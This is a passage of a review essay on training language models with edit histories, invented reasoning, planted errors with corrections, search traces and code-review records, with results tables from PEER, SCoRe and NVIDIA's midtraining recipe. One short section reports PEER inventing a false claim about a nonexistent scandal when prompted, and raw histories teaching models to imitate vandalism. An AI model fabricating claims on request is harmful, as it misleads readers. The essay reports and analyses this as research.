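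- PEER-Document reads both texts and the plan, and writes a source that could have supported the edit.

The last three make training data for the first. PEER-Undo can turn an ordinary finished text into an artificial history by removing one edit at a time. PEER-Explain proposes several replacements for a vague comment, and the researchers keep whichever makes the real edit most probable according to PEER-Edit. For the lighthouse, "correct the height using the survey" would probably be chosen over "updated". This filter is useful, but it favors comments that help predict the edit, whether or not they match what the editor was thinking.

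### What the edit models gained

Models predicted edits better when given more of the revision history. Reid and Neubig measured this with perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely options. On Wikipedia, perplexity fell from 57.3 with only the current version to 53.9 with one earlier edit and 50.8 with two. Adding the editor's comment lowered it by 2.6 points with only the current version but by just 0.9 with two earlier edits, so the comment and the history seem to supply some of the same information. Crowdworkers also rated the model's edits as more natural when it was given one earlier edit (3.2 out of 5) than when it was given none (2.5).

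The history was especially useful around vandalism. For spam-like edits that somebody reverted, including one earlier edit reduced the perplexity of the new text from 123.9 to 67.8. Restoring a vandalised page requires remembering the earlier text but very little judgement of evidence, so the overall gain may overstate what the model learned about reasons. Training on raw histories also taught the models to imitate vandalism as well as its repair. In one sample, a model replaced a sentence about Europe with random letters, then restored part of it at the next step.

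All of these comparisons are between edit models. Faruqui and colleagues had earlier compared models trained on insertions with models trained on ordinary text, and concluded that the two encode different aspects of meaning and discourse. Their tasks were to choose where in a sentence to insert a given phrase and to suggest a phrase for a given position, which have little to do with belief.

PEER provides better evidence about reasons and sources. On a test set of real Wikipedia edits, it reproduced the editor's new text exactly in 23.1% of cases when it had both the comment and the documents. The rate was 18.0% for a version trained and tested without comments, 19.8% without documents, and 13.5% without either, so the model was using both. However, the system that found the documents had access to the edited text, so some documents may have revealed the answer. Comments can also reveal it,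 as an instruction to change 31 to 34 does.

Schick and colleagues also tested PEER on six editing tasks it had not specifically trained for. They used SARI, a score out of 100 that compares the words a model adds, deletes and keeps with those in a human edit. Returning the input unchanged would have scored 28.9. PEER, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 42.0, while the best comparison model built from the same base averaged 24.1 and InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, averaged 39.4. PEER's average rose to 43.6 when it had trained on the machine-written comments, which suggests that the real comments were of limited quality. These tasks involved few changes of mind, since they included grammar, simplification and neutral phrasing, and the test taken from IteraTeR used only edits that preserve meaning. On the task of inserting a sentence based on a supplied document, PEER scored 35.5,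 barely above the 33.6 for changing nothing.

The most relevant comparison is with a model called WikiLM. It started from the same base model as PEER and trained on the same data with the same settings, but it never saw the text before an edit. It learned to write the new text from the title and documents alone. The researchers then asked both models to write introductions for 400 Wikipedia articles. They measured overlap with the real introduction (ROUGE-1) and used an automatic score for faithfulness to the supplied documents (QuestEval):

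| Model | Overlap with the real text | Faithfulness to the documents |
|---|---|---|
| WikiLM | 38.4 | 38.7 |
| PEER, working alone | 37.7 | 40.6 |
| PEER, with three generic human plans | 39.4 | 41.1 |
| PEER, with human plans and its own in turn | 39.5 | 41.0 |

Working alone, PEER, the model trained on edits, wrote introductions that matched the real ones slightly less closely than WikiLM's did but stayed closer to the sources. When people gave it plans, it scored about a point higher than WikiLM on overlap with the real introductions, even though the plans were the same for every article and amounted to "create page" and "add more information". Schick and colleagues suggest that WikiLM got more training in writing whole passages, because PEER learns only the replacement from an edit that changes one word, while WikiLM learns the entire paragraph. The difference in faithfulness is relevant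 here, but PEER also made several passes at each text, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the training data from that of repeated editing. WikiLM's data was also closer to unordered versions than to final ones, since it trained on the text as it stood after each edit.

One demonstration of PEER shows both an appealing and a worrying side of such a model. PEER was writing an introduction about itself when a researcher gave it the plan "Add info on the scandal". There was no scandal, but PEER generated a false claim about one involving internet censorship. At the next step, with no human plan, it wrote "remove unsourced claim" and deleted the false claim. Wikipedia's editors often remove claims that lack a source, and the model seems to have learned to do the same. It had no comparable tendency to refuse an instruction with a false premise. The researchers chose one of three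 outputs at each step, so the example shows that the model could behave this way but not how often it would.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. PEER could read about a thousand tokens at a time, and general-purpose assistants now edit much longer documents on request. Work on specialized edit models has continued on a small scale. *Reviser* also compares a draft-editing version of its cursor model with a model of the same size that rewrites the draft from start to finish. Both were trained on the same examples, about a billion tokens of source and target text. The cursor model scored 7.2 SARI points higher at 100 million parameters and 4.5 higher at 300 million, with a third of the steps. The rewriting model was better at correcting grammar and at leaving correct text alone. Leaving correct text alone matters for open-mindedness, because an editor that changes text too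 readily will damage claims that were right. The experiment compares ways of writing edits out, so it cannot show whether edits are better training data than finished text. Large-scale use of real histories has moved mostly to software, as in the NVIDIA recipe.

### Inventing the thoughts behind a finished text

Most prose has no public revision history. One way around this is to generate earlier drafts, as PEER-Undo does. Training on the resulting artificial edits improved PEER's match with real edits by 84% on web forum questions about gardening, 71% on those about politics and 48% on those about films, though from low starting points. More recent work leaves the text unchanged and generates the thinking that might have led to it.

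Ruan and colleagues divided each web page into chunks of about eight sentences and had the language model GPT-4o-mini invent a thought for each one. In the training data, the thought appears before its chunk about half the time and after it the other half. The first order teaches the small model being trained to use thoughts when predicting text, and the second teaches it to produce thoughts from text. The model reached 25.4% on the MATH problems, compared with 11.2% for one trained on the same number of tokens from unrepeated web pages. The thoughts were less useful when the researchers mixed them in with unrelated chunks of text. Accuracy fell to 22.4% on MATH and from 33.6% to 20.2% on grade-school problems.

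The small model could then take over the job of inventing thoughts. It proposed four for each chunk, and the researchers picked one at random, with the odds in proportion to this weight:

weight = p(thought and text together) ÷ p(thought, given the text)

A thought gets a high weight if it is plausible in itself and makes the text easy to predict, but is not just the most obvious thing to write after reading the text. The weight doesn't depend on whether the person who wrote the text ever had the thought. Training on the chosen thoughts improved the model, which then proposed better ones, and scores on MATH rose for three rounds.

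Later studies extended the method beyond mathematics. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) applied it to 150,000 extracts from US court opinions and 150,000 scientific and mathematical texts. The researchers continued the pretraining of Google's Gemma2-9B model, either on the texts alone or with an invented thought before each one. They tested the resulting models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Accuracy was 69.1% with thoughts and 67.3% without for the scientific texts, and 68.1% with thoughts and 66.7% without for the legal texts. The models trained with thoughts were still ahead after equal numbers of training tokens, and their advantage reached about 8 points on the hardest questions. Adding thoughts to the court opinions also raised accuracy on science questions from 66.2% to 68.3%, which suggests that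 the model learned something more general than law.

Kim and colleagues found a similar benefit on general web text. Inserting 32 invented rationales into each page was as effective as using 1.80 times as much real data, compared with 1.64 times for the joined paraphrases. In both this study and the study by Ruan and colleagues, a stronger model wrote the thoughts, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge rather than the form of the text. The rounds in which Ruan and colleagues' small model learned from its own thoughts are partial evidence against this, although it had started from thoughts by GPT-4o-mini.

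Other projects focus on writing itself. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) starts with 16,000 pairs of requests and good answers, including academic and creative pieces, and works backwards to a plausible train of thought for each. It reports strong performance on open-ended writing. *R2-Write* (2026) found that reasoning models gain much less from extended thinking in open-ended writing than in mathematics, and traced this to a lack of effective reflection and revision. It generates trains of thought with more of both, then rewards good reflection during reinforcement learning. This improved results on several writing and research tests. For *COIG-Writer* (2025), a collection of Chinese creative writing, people reconstructed a likely prompt and a series of creative decisions from each finished piece. They checked that every step followed from the ones before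 and that nothing contradicted the text.

The objection to all this is that invented hesitation is not evidence of how anyone thought. The checks in COIG-Writer, for instance, establish only that an account of the writing process is coherent, and a coherent account can be false. This hardly matters for performance on tests, since an invented derivation can teach algebra just as well as a real one, and the gains above are large enough to take seriously. It matters much more if the aim is to teach a model when to change its mind.

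One of the examples that Ishibashi and colleagues print shows the problem. The original text is a court's explanation of why it will keep some companies' pricing information out of its published decision. The invented thought before it begins, "OK, I need to justify redacting information from the court decision." After a "Wait", a "Hmm" and an "Aha!", it reaches the reason the court gave. The imagined judge never considers publishing the information. In their other example, a proof in algebra, the writer stops to ask, "Wait, does this really follow from the definitions?" and finds that it does. Ishibashi and colleagues had instructed the generating model to include spontaneous expressions like these, and it had the conclusion in its input when it wrote them.

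In a real page history, the strength of an objection affects what comes next. The remark about the coastguard survey changed the height, and a remark that 31 "looks a bit low" might not have. A model can learn from the difference. When a generator starts from the finished text, the claim survives whatever doubt the generator writes, because the text after the thought is already fixed. Predicting that text gives the model no reason to distinguish good objections from bad ones. The model might learn to pause, consider and carry on as before, which would look like open-mindedness to a casual reader. This training could even weaken the useful effect of the word "Wait" that Tsui observed, if the model learned to treat the word as a sign that nothing was wrong.

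This criticism is weaker for methods that invent a mistaken draft as well as a thought, since the text then does change. But the generator still has to guess the mistake, and it will tend to choose errors that look like errors to someone who knows the answer. Researchers could check this directly using Wikipedia, by giving a generator the final version of a page, asking it to reconstruct the doubts and false starts behind it, and counting how often it picks out the claims that editors had got wrong. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

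## Training on mistakes and their corrections in maths and search

When a language model invents the errors behind a finished text, they may not resemble the errors people make, or even be errors. In mathematics, we can at least be sure that they are errors, because a program can write a problem, solve it and generate a step that is known to be wrong. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this method to make what is still the cleanest comparison of training on error-free text and training on corrected text. They trained some models on flawless solutions and others on solutions to the same kind of problem that also contained mistakes, each immediately followed by its correction.

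Their problems imitate grade-school word problems. Each one describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school's film studio, and asks for one of them. The solver must work out the quantities in an order that respects these dependencies. The researchers removed most other sources of difficulty. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 22, and no step combines more than two numbers. There are over 90 trillion solution templates, so a model can't get far by memorising them. The number of operations in the solution sets the difficulty. In the medium sets, the training problems needed at most 15 operations and the hardest test problems needed 23. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, could not solve problems that needed more than ten operations.

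The most common mistake on these problems is to start on a quantity too early, before working out everything it depends on. The corrected training data contains false starts of exactly this kind. Before each step, with probability p, the program inserts the opening words of a step that isn't possible yet, followed by a special token, BACK. It then draws again, so a second false start can follow the first. Here is an invented example, much simpler than theirs. There are seven crates, each crate holds five more lamps than there are crates, and the question is how many lamps there are in total. A solution with one false start would read:

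> Define total lamps as BACK. Define crates as c; so c = 7. Define lamps per crate as m; so m = 5 + 7 = 12. Define total lamps as t; so t = 7 × 12 = 15.

(The product is 84, which leaves 15 after subtracting 23 three times.)

Ye and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, because false starts make solutions longer and using equal numbers of problems would have given the models trained on corrections more text. Models whose data contained more false starts were therefore trained on fewer problems. The researchers also kept the learning rate that worked best for error-free data, which if anything favoured the error-free model.

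The models trained on corrected text were more accurate, and their advantage grew with p. The table shows results for the hardest tier of one medium set and the average over all the test sets. The masked columns come from models trained with a loss mask on the false starts:

| p | False starts per step in the data | Hardest tier | Hardest tier, masked | Average | Average, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
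| 0 (error-free) | 0 | 78.3% | – | 91.8% | – |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 78.8% | 82.3% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 81.7% | 84.0% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 88.3% | 90.9% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 94.5% | 93.2% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Masking was unnecessary. It helped a little on the hardest tier when false starts were rare, but never changed the overall average by more than 0.2 points.

### Why the models did not learn to make mistakes

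It seems odd that a model could train on so many errors without picking up the habit of making them. The chance of at least one false start before a step is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which gives:

expected false starts per step = p + p² + p³ + … = p ÷ (1 − p)

At p = 0.2, each step has an average of 0.25 false starts, so a twelve-step solution in the training data contains three on average. But a model trained on this data without a mask made fewer than 0.3 per problem, even on long problems. In the data, each step begins correctly 80% of the time, so a model that writes the most likely continuation will begin correctly.

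This holds even at p = 0.5, because the errors are spread over many possibilities. If two quantities are ready to be worked out and eight are not, each correct start has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%. The models trained at this rate made two to four false starts per problem, and masking reduced the number. They still found the shortest solutions, without working out quantities they didn't need.

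The argument depends on the errors being scattered, which limits how far it applies to revision records, because people often make the same mistake. If ten websites copied the date 1858 from the tourist leaflet, then 1858 might well be the likeliest continuation, and nothing in this experiment suggests that a model would avoid it. The BACK token also marks every error as soon as it appears, whereas a page history may leave an error unmarked for years. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, similar flags reduced the harm from plausible errors, but masking alone did not help.

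Real solutions don't come with premature steps, so Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler substitute. They took a step from later in the same solution and inserted its opening as a false start, which a program can do without understanding the problem. At p = 0.1, average accuracy was 95.5%, about as good as with genuine errors. At p = 0.5 it fell to 74.6%, far below the 91.8% from error-free training, probably because some later steps are already possible at the earlier point, so the data includes retractions of valid steps. Models trained on these fake mistakes also retried more often. Genuine errors did no harm at p = 0.5, which suggests that a model can learn from a great many retractions if they are warranted. For page histories, the share of edits that were justified may therefore matter more than the number of edits.

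### Whether a model has to learn correction in pretraining

Noticing an error and fixing it turned out to be different skills. Ye and colleagues found that the internal states of models trained only on correct solutions already carried information about errors. A small classifier that read those states predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. It detected real mistakes about 60% of the time just after the model made them. The researchers then had the classifier send the model back to the end of the previous sentence whenever it detected an error, with up to ten retries per solution. On the hardest problems of the other medium set, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, whereas pretraining on false starts raised it to 95%.

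They next tested whether fine-tuning could add the missing skill, by taking a model pretrained on error-free solutions and training it further on solutions with false starts at p = 0.2. They used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model's weights and learning a relatively small set of adjustments to them. On the hardest tier in the table, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 59.4% with the smallest set of adjustments and to 74.1% with the largest. Masking made much more difference here, raising the two figures to 73.0% and 77.3%, but both were still below the original 78.3%.

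Ye and colleagues concluded that corrections belong in pretraining and strongly discouraged teaching them by fine-tuning, but a model can evidently learn correction later if the training is long enough and can change all the weights. When they fine-tuned all the weights on as many tokens as in pretraining, accuracy reached 88.6%, about the same as that of a model that had seen false starts from the beginning. They call this continued pretraining rather than fine-tuning, and it did no better than spending the same total number of tokens on text containing corrections.

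Later work on general-purpose models also counts against the strong version of the claim. Tsui greatly reduced the self-correction blind spot with only a few thousand reasoning traces. In the same paper, two Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 600,000 traces had blind spots 84.1% smaller, on average, than the models they started from. These results can be reconciled with the 2024 experiment by Ye and colleagues, whose models had not been trained on any corrections before fine-tuning. Llama had been trained on a large part of the web, including text in which people correct themselves, so fine-tuning could strengthen an existing skill.

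Allen-Zhu, who also worked on the 2024 experiment, gives similar advice about reasoning in general in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the same series. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens of web text. When they didn't write out their reasoning, none could reliably answer a question that required combining two facts from the prompt, such as giving Bob's birth year when the prompt gives Ann's and states that they were born in the same year. Allen-Zhu recommends including reasoning examples from early in pretraining, because later training tends to sharpen skills a model already has rather than add new ones. The experiment didn't test correction, so it supports the argument about timing only by analogy.

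*RetrySQL* (2025) applies the same format outside arithmetic, to writing database queries. Like the earlier work, it begins by testing whether a model's internal states distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

### Search traces and number puzzles

False starts last only a few words, but Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on much longer detours in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. They used Countdown, the number puzzle also used in the later comparison of Qwen and Llama. They generated 500,000 puzzles with four numbers each and had twelve simple search programs look for solutions. Each program left a trace of the combinations it had tried, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions. The researchers trained one model with 250 million parameters on these traces, and another on only the best path to the answer for each puzzle.

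The model trained on search traces solved 51.27% of new puzzles, while the model trained on optimal paths solved 25.73%. Only 57% of the search traces had reached a solution, so the better model was trained on far fewer correct answers. This finding became a popular argument for training models on the messy process of solving a problem as well as the solution.

However, the search model did far more work at test time than the other model, which wrote a single short path. The search model could fill thousands of tokens with attempts, and its answer counted as correct if a valid path appeared anywhere in them. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* by allowing both kinds of model the same amount of computation. Their search model wrote one long trace, while their direct model, trained only on correct solutions, made many separate attempts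 and succeeded if any of them was right. They also limited the direct model's Countdown training to the 285,000 puzzles that the search program had solved, so that it would not see more solutions than the search model.

When both models used the same amount of computation, the direct model consistently did better on Countdown, while the search model did better on hard Sudoku grids with about 20 of the 81 cells filled. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the depth of the search, since Sudoku requires many more choices in a row. The quality of the traces also mattered, as the program that produced them solved about 98% of the Sudoku grids but only 57% of the Countdown puzzles. Increasing the Countdown search model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't improve its results, because it was already close to the level of the program it imitated. The direct model did improve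 with size, which widened its lead.

The researchers found two more specific weaknesses in the Countdown search model. It tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the search program did, while the direct model solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts. The search model also wrote out steps it could have done silently. When the researchers left one intermediate step out of the traces, the search model caught up with the direct model.

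By contrast, the models Ye and colleagues trained mostly avoided the errors in their training data, probably because those errors were harder to predict. Ye and colleagues chose false starts at random, so no single one was likely. A search program explores in a fixed order, so the most likely next line is often a particular wrong branch, and a model that predicts text well will write it. Page histories probably fall in between, because they contain both random slips and common misconceptions.

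The matched comparison also favours the direct model in one respect. It counts a puzzle as solved if any of many attempts is right, which assumes a perfect checker that can pick out the correct one without extra computation. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and note that other tasks would need another way to choose an answer, such as a majority vote. A sum is easy to check, but if a model gives 1858, 1868 and 1871 in three separate attempts to say when a lighthouse opened, it is harder to tell which, if any, is right. For questions like that, being able to reconsider within a single answer may help more than the Countdown results imply.

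### Why imitating corrections can fail

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a commercial model could learn to revise its answers from examples of revision. After Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answered a competition problem from MATH, they told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error. They used the same wording whether or not the first answer was right.

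Before any special training, this message did more harm than good. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model abandoned many right answers. The researchers then fine-tuned it on revisions it had generated itself. One dataset kept only the attempts in which it had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also made a version of each that included cases where both answers were right. The last two columns give shares of all problems:

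| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
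| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The best fine-tuned model gained only 1.8 points from its second attempt. The second row shows a risk of training on revision records. A model that saw only successful revisions became more likely to give up a right answer, as one might expect if every challenge in its training data had been justified. Adding examples of right answers that stayed the same fixed this, but the last fine-tuned model then never changed a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one. Page histories have a similar gap, because they record edits but few of the challenges that editors considered and rejected. Reverts and talk pages would supply some of those cases.

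Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is distribution shift, a mismatch between the examples a model trains on and the situations it later faces. During fine-tuning, the model got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new answers. They call the second cause behaviour collapse. A model can fit the training data by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it with few or no changes, and the fine-tuned models mostly did that.

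In their programming experiment, fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right programs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. This fits Tsui's blind spot and strengthens the worry that page histories might teach a model to correct others' mistakes but not its own.

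The mismatch can persist even when the planted errors look exactly like real ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. They planted one to four wrong steps in a fifth of the solutions, following each with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step, and masked the wrong steps. They had modelled the planted errors on the mistakes models make after training on clean solutions. For multiplication, 10,000 draws from their error generator reproduced at least 95% of a sample of real mistakes digit for digit.

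Training on planted errors improved multiplication by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, two of the three models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing. The models had learned to correct planted errors much better than natural ones. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the errors made by a version of Qwen2.5 trained on clean solutions. In multiplication, it flagged 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the wrong number.

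A plausible explanation is that planted errors mostly land on steps the model would have got right, so the mistake differs from what the model would predict. A natural error occurs where the model's own prediction is wrong, so checking the step is likely to produce the same wrong answer. Wu and colleagues suspected at first that the cause was that checking a multiplication is as hard as doing it. They added Sudoku because a bad move there is easy to check, but recognition of natural errors still collapsed. Ye and colleagues may have succeeded where this experiment failed because they trained from scratch on far more text, or because beginning a step too early is an unusually simple error.

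In the pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, where the student model learned to predict corrections but did not recover better from errors, the researchers replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the usual training updates with training on verified corrections. None of these proportions improved recovery. At 100%, average accuracy on five sets of competition problems fell below that of the untrained model, by 7.25 points for the model with 4 billion parameters and 2.42 for the one with 8 billion. The recovery test was weak because it covered only 25 and 20 questions, and the untrained models already got 86–92% of them right, which left little room to improve.

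In the main study in the same paper, the teacher was a copy of the model that could see the worked solution. It recovered from a student's error in 74.5–88.5% of attempts, but when asked directly whether a piece of faulty reasoning was correct so far, it spotted the error at most 25.5% of the time. It could evidently reach the right answer without locating the mistake, perhaps by solving the problem afresh, so its corrections may have contained little information about how to find mistakes.

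Models also generally seem to learn more easily from text that resembles their own output. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared small models fine-tuned on a larger model's solutions with small models trained on correct solutions written by people. The larger model's solutions could be better training data than the human ones even when their final answers were wrong. Gemma-2-2B reached 23% on MATH after training on machine-written solutions and 17% after training on human-written ones. Correctness still mattered on harder tasks. On Countdown, the same model reached 36% after training on machine-written solutions with right answers and 16% after training on those with wrong answers.

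These results suggest that human page histories may be hard for a model to learn from, since both the errors and the wording come from people rather than from the model itself. Chandra and colleagues found that results improved when a language model paraphrased the human solutions. A developer could do the same with editors' comments, but the paraphrasing might alter the editors' reasons.

### What reinforcement learning changed

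In reinforcement learning a model practises on its own attempts, which removes the distribution shift. Kumar and colleagues found that this was not enough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning with two attempts, both answers improved but the difference between them did not, because the model again learned to answer as well as it could and then leave the answer alone. Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns its reward for the second answer while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't succeed by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to revise. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for the second:

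bonus = α × (reward for the second answer − reward for the first answer)

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. The bonus is therefore +α when the answer changes from wrong to right, −α when it changes from right to wrong, and zero when both answers are right or both are wrong.

With SCoRe, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, since the original model had lost 11.2 points between attempts. The model learned mainly to keep its right answers. It changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4% of problems instead of 15.8%, which accounts for 14.4 of the 15.6 points. The other 1.2 points came from correcting wrong answers on 5.8% of problems instead of 4.6%. It still corrected only about one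 in seven of its wrong first answers. In programming it improved more at correcting mistakes, fixing 15.2% of problems on the second attempt, up from 7.9%, and its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts.

Reinforcement learning also made models less limited by the flaws in their training traces. Gandhi and colleagues found signs of this in 2024, when further training with feedback on correctness raised their search model's accuracy by 5 or 6 points. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of puzzles on which the original traces had failed, and about 4% of those that none of the search programs could solve. Qin and colleagues saw a larger effect. Learning to backtrack had worked poorly on Countdown by itself, but after reinforcement learning on puzzles from its earlier training, their search model solved nearly 70% of new ones, compared with 57% for the program that produced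 its traces. Its pattern of mistakes also no longer matched the program's. The direct model improved greatly on first attempts, solving just over 40% of puzzles, but its attempts became more alike, so making many of them helped less than before.

How much backtracking a model should see before reinforcement learning depends on the task. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on solutions with a fixed number of detours, then applied reinforcement learning. On Arc 1D, a fairly easy pattern puzzle, solutions with no detours worked best. On Countdown, one detour was best, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 69.7% with one, 38.9% with none and 32.4% with three. On Sudoku, most of the models did best with five detours and one did best with ten. The Sudoku results were erratic, though. Qwen2.5-3B scored 28.9% with five detours but zero with one or ten. Three puzzles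 are too few to establish a rule, but on Countdown and Arc 1D, training on more detours clearly could lower a model's score.

As of late 2026, some findings from 2024 have held up better than others. Nobody seems to have overturned the result that false starts improve accuracy on synthetic problems, even without a mask. The advice never to teach correction by fine-tuning now looks too strong, at least for models whose pretraining included some corrections. The advantage of search traces over clean solutions depends on the puzzle and on how much computation each model may use. The distinction between a model correcting supplied errors and correcting its own has held up best, since Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between planted and natural errors. SCoRe's separate second attempt has proved less essential. As Cai and colleagues describe, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's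 o1 backtrack within a single long answer, and developers now commonly reward only the final result. But when Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B directly in this way, it did not backtrack on most tasks, so what a model has learned beforehand still matters.

### The limits of checkable answers

All of these experiments depend on knowing which answers are right. Ye and colleagues could insert a false start only because their program tracked which quantities were ready to be computed, and SCoRe uses an answer key to calculate its bonus. Disputed questions, such as whether a minimum wage reduces employment, have no answer key. To use the same method on them, developers would have to decide for themselves which changes of mind to reward, and the model would learn their judgement along with the habit of revising.

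The model is also only fixing its own slips, which is a different ability from changing a belief in proportion to new evidence. A Countdown puzzle, for example, contains everything needed to solve it. SCoRe comes closest to testing open-mindedness, because it counts how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one after a vague hint that something might be wrong. But the hint contains no argument, so the count can't show whether the model would respond differently to good and bad objections. The experiments measure accuracy, and a model could do well on all of them while dismissing every argument against its views on history or politics.

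## Training on commit histories and code review

Model developers use human revision records on a larger scale in software than in any other field. Programmers often object to one another's work in writing, and their tools save these exchanges. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a project that trains models on such records, estimates that public repositories contain about 300 million pull requests (proposed code changes).

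A repository holds a project's files and their history. Each commit in the history records the lines removed and added (the diff) and a short message about the change. A pull request groups one or more commits and usually adds a description, a link to an issue (a bug report or feature request) and a discussion. In a review thread, a reviewer comments on particular lines, and the author replies, changes the code, or both.

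Suppose a program prints tide tables, and a user reports that in summer the times for Harrow Point are an hour early. A programmer opens a pull request that adds an hour from March to October. A reviewer objects that this would make the tables wrong for ports that don't change their clocks, so the programmer adds a commit that looks up each port's time zone. The pull request preserves the user's report, both attempted fixes, and the reviewer's objection. It doesn't show that the programmer first blamed the tide data, read six irrelevant files, and abandoned an earlier fix because it made two tests fail.

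*daVinci-Dev* describes the same gap in general terms. A commit history shows which files changed, but not how the programmer found them, what they read before editing, or how test results shaped later revisions. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) reports that pull requests by AI agents mostly contain the diff and a generated description, and often omit the log of the agent's run. Most of these pull requests receive no review, and other agents often review the rest. Human objections may therefore become scarcer in new records as agents write more of the code.

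### NVIDIA's midtraining recipe

Singhal and colleagues published NVIDIA's recipe in October 2026. They took base models from the company's Nemotron family and trained them for up to 500 billion tokens, in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. The mixture was:

| Source | Share of tokens | What the loss mask covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests and linked issues | 40.8% | Repetitive formatting |
| Whole repositories in their current state | 20.0% | File headers |
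| Replayed pretraining data | 20.0% | – |
| Agentic traces | 10.0% | Everything the tools return |
| Other long documents | 5.0% | – |
| Diff data from commit histories | 3.0% | Diff headers, hashes, authors, dates and some context |
| Build and test logs | 1.2% | Timestamps, machine names and boilerplate |

The largest source is 12.1 million merged pull requests. Each example shows the model the project's file tree and relevant code, then trains it to reconstruct the programmer's changes. Examples also include the linked issue, the review discussion and successive versions of the change when these are available. For pull requests with a linked issue, a language model checks that the issue and the change match. One of the seven faults it checks for is a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one. Treating reverts as faults makes sense if the aim is to teach a model to resolve issues, but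 a revert is also one of the clearest signs that a project's developers have changed their minds.

The diff data includes 377,618 code-evolution documents, which resemble the ordered page histories described earlier. Each gives a file's initial state, the real commits that changed it from oldest to newest, and its final state. Most are short, with a median of three commits and a maximum of 59. The model is trained to produce the commit messages, the diffs and the final state, but not the initial state. So if a commit adds a line that programmers later delete, the model is still trained to write that line.

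These documents teach a model to track changes. On LoCoDiff, a test that supplies a file's full history and asks for its final state, a model reproduced 29.8% of files exactly after training on 10 billion tokens of a mixture that was half diff data, compared with 1.3% after the same amount of training without diff data. But the test supplies every change, so a model can succeed without judging whether any of them was a good idea.

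### What the human records added

The most informative experiment compared three versions of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters. One had no midtraining, one had 100 billion tokens of the mixture without agentic traces, and one had 100 billion tokens of the full mixture. All three then received identical fine-tuning on another 100 billion tokens. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The last column averages results on that test over six harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its files and tools:

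| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench | Verified, six harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 48.1% |
| Natural records only | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% | 49.9% |
| Natural records and agentic traces | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% | 59.8% |

Natural records alone added 0.8 points on the main test. Singhal and colleagues ran each comparison once and warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. After a shorter round of fine-tuning, the model midtrained on natural records scored 56.1%, compared with 57.1% for the model without midtraining. The "natural records" also include finished repositories and machine logs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of revision records.

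Adding traces raised the score by a further 3.0 points, and by 9.9 points on average across the six harnesses. The traces contain much of what pull requests leave out, such as the files an agent opened, the tests it ran and its recovery from failures. But some of the gain may come from the traces' resemblance to the fine-tuning data and the test, or from the skill of the other models that produced them. The results support using logs of the whole process, but they don't show how much the failures contribute, because the researchers did not try removing only the failed attempts from the traces.

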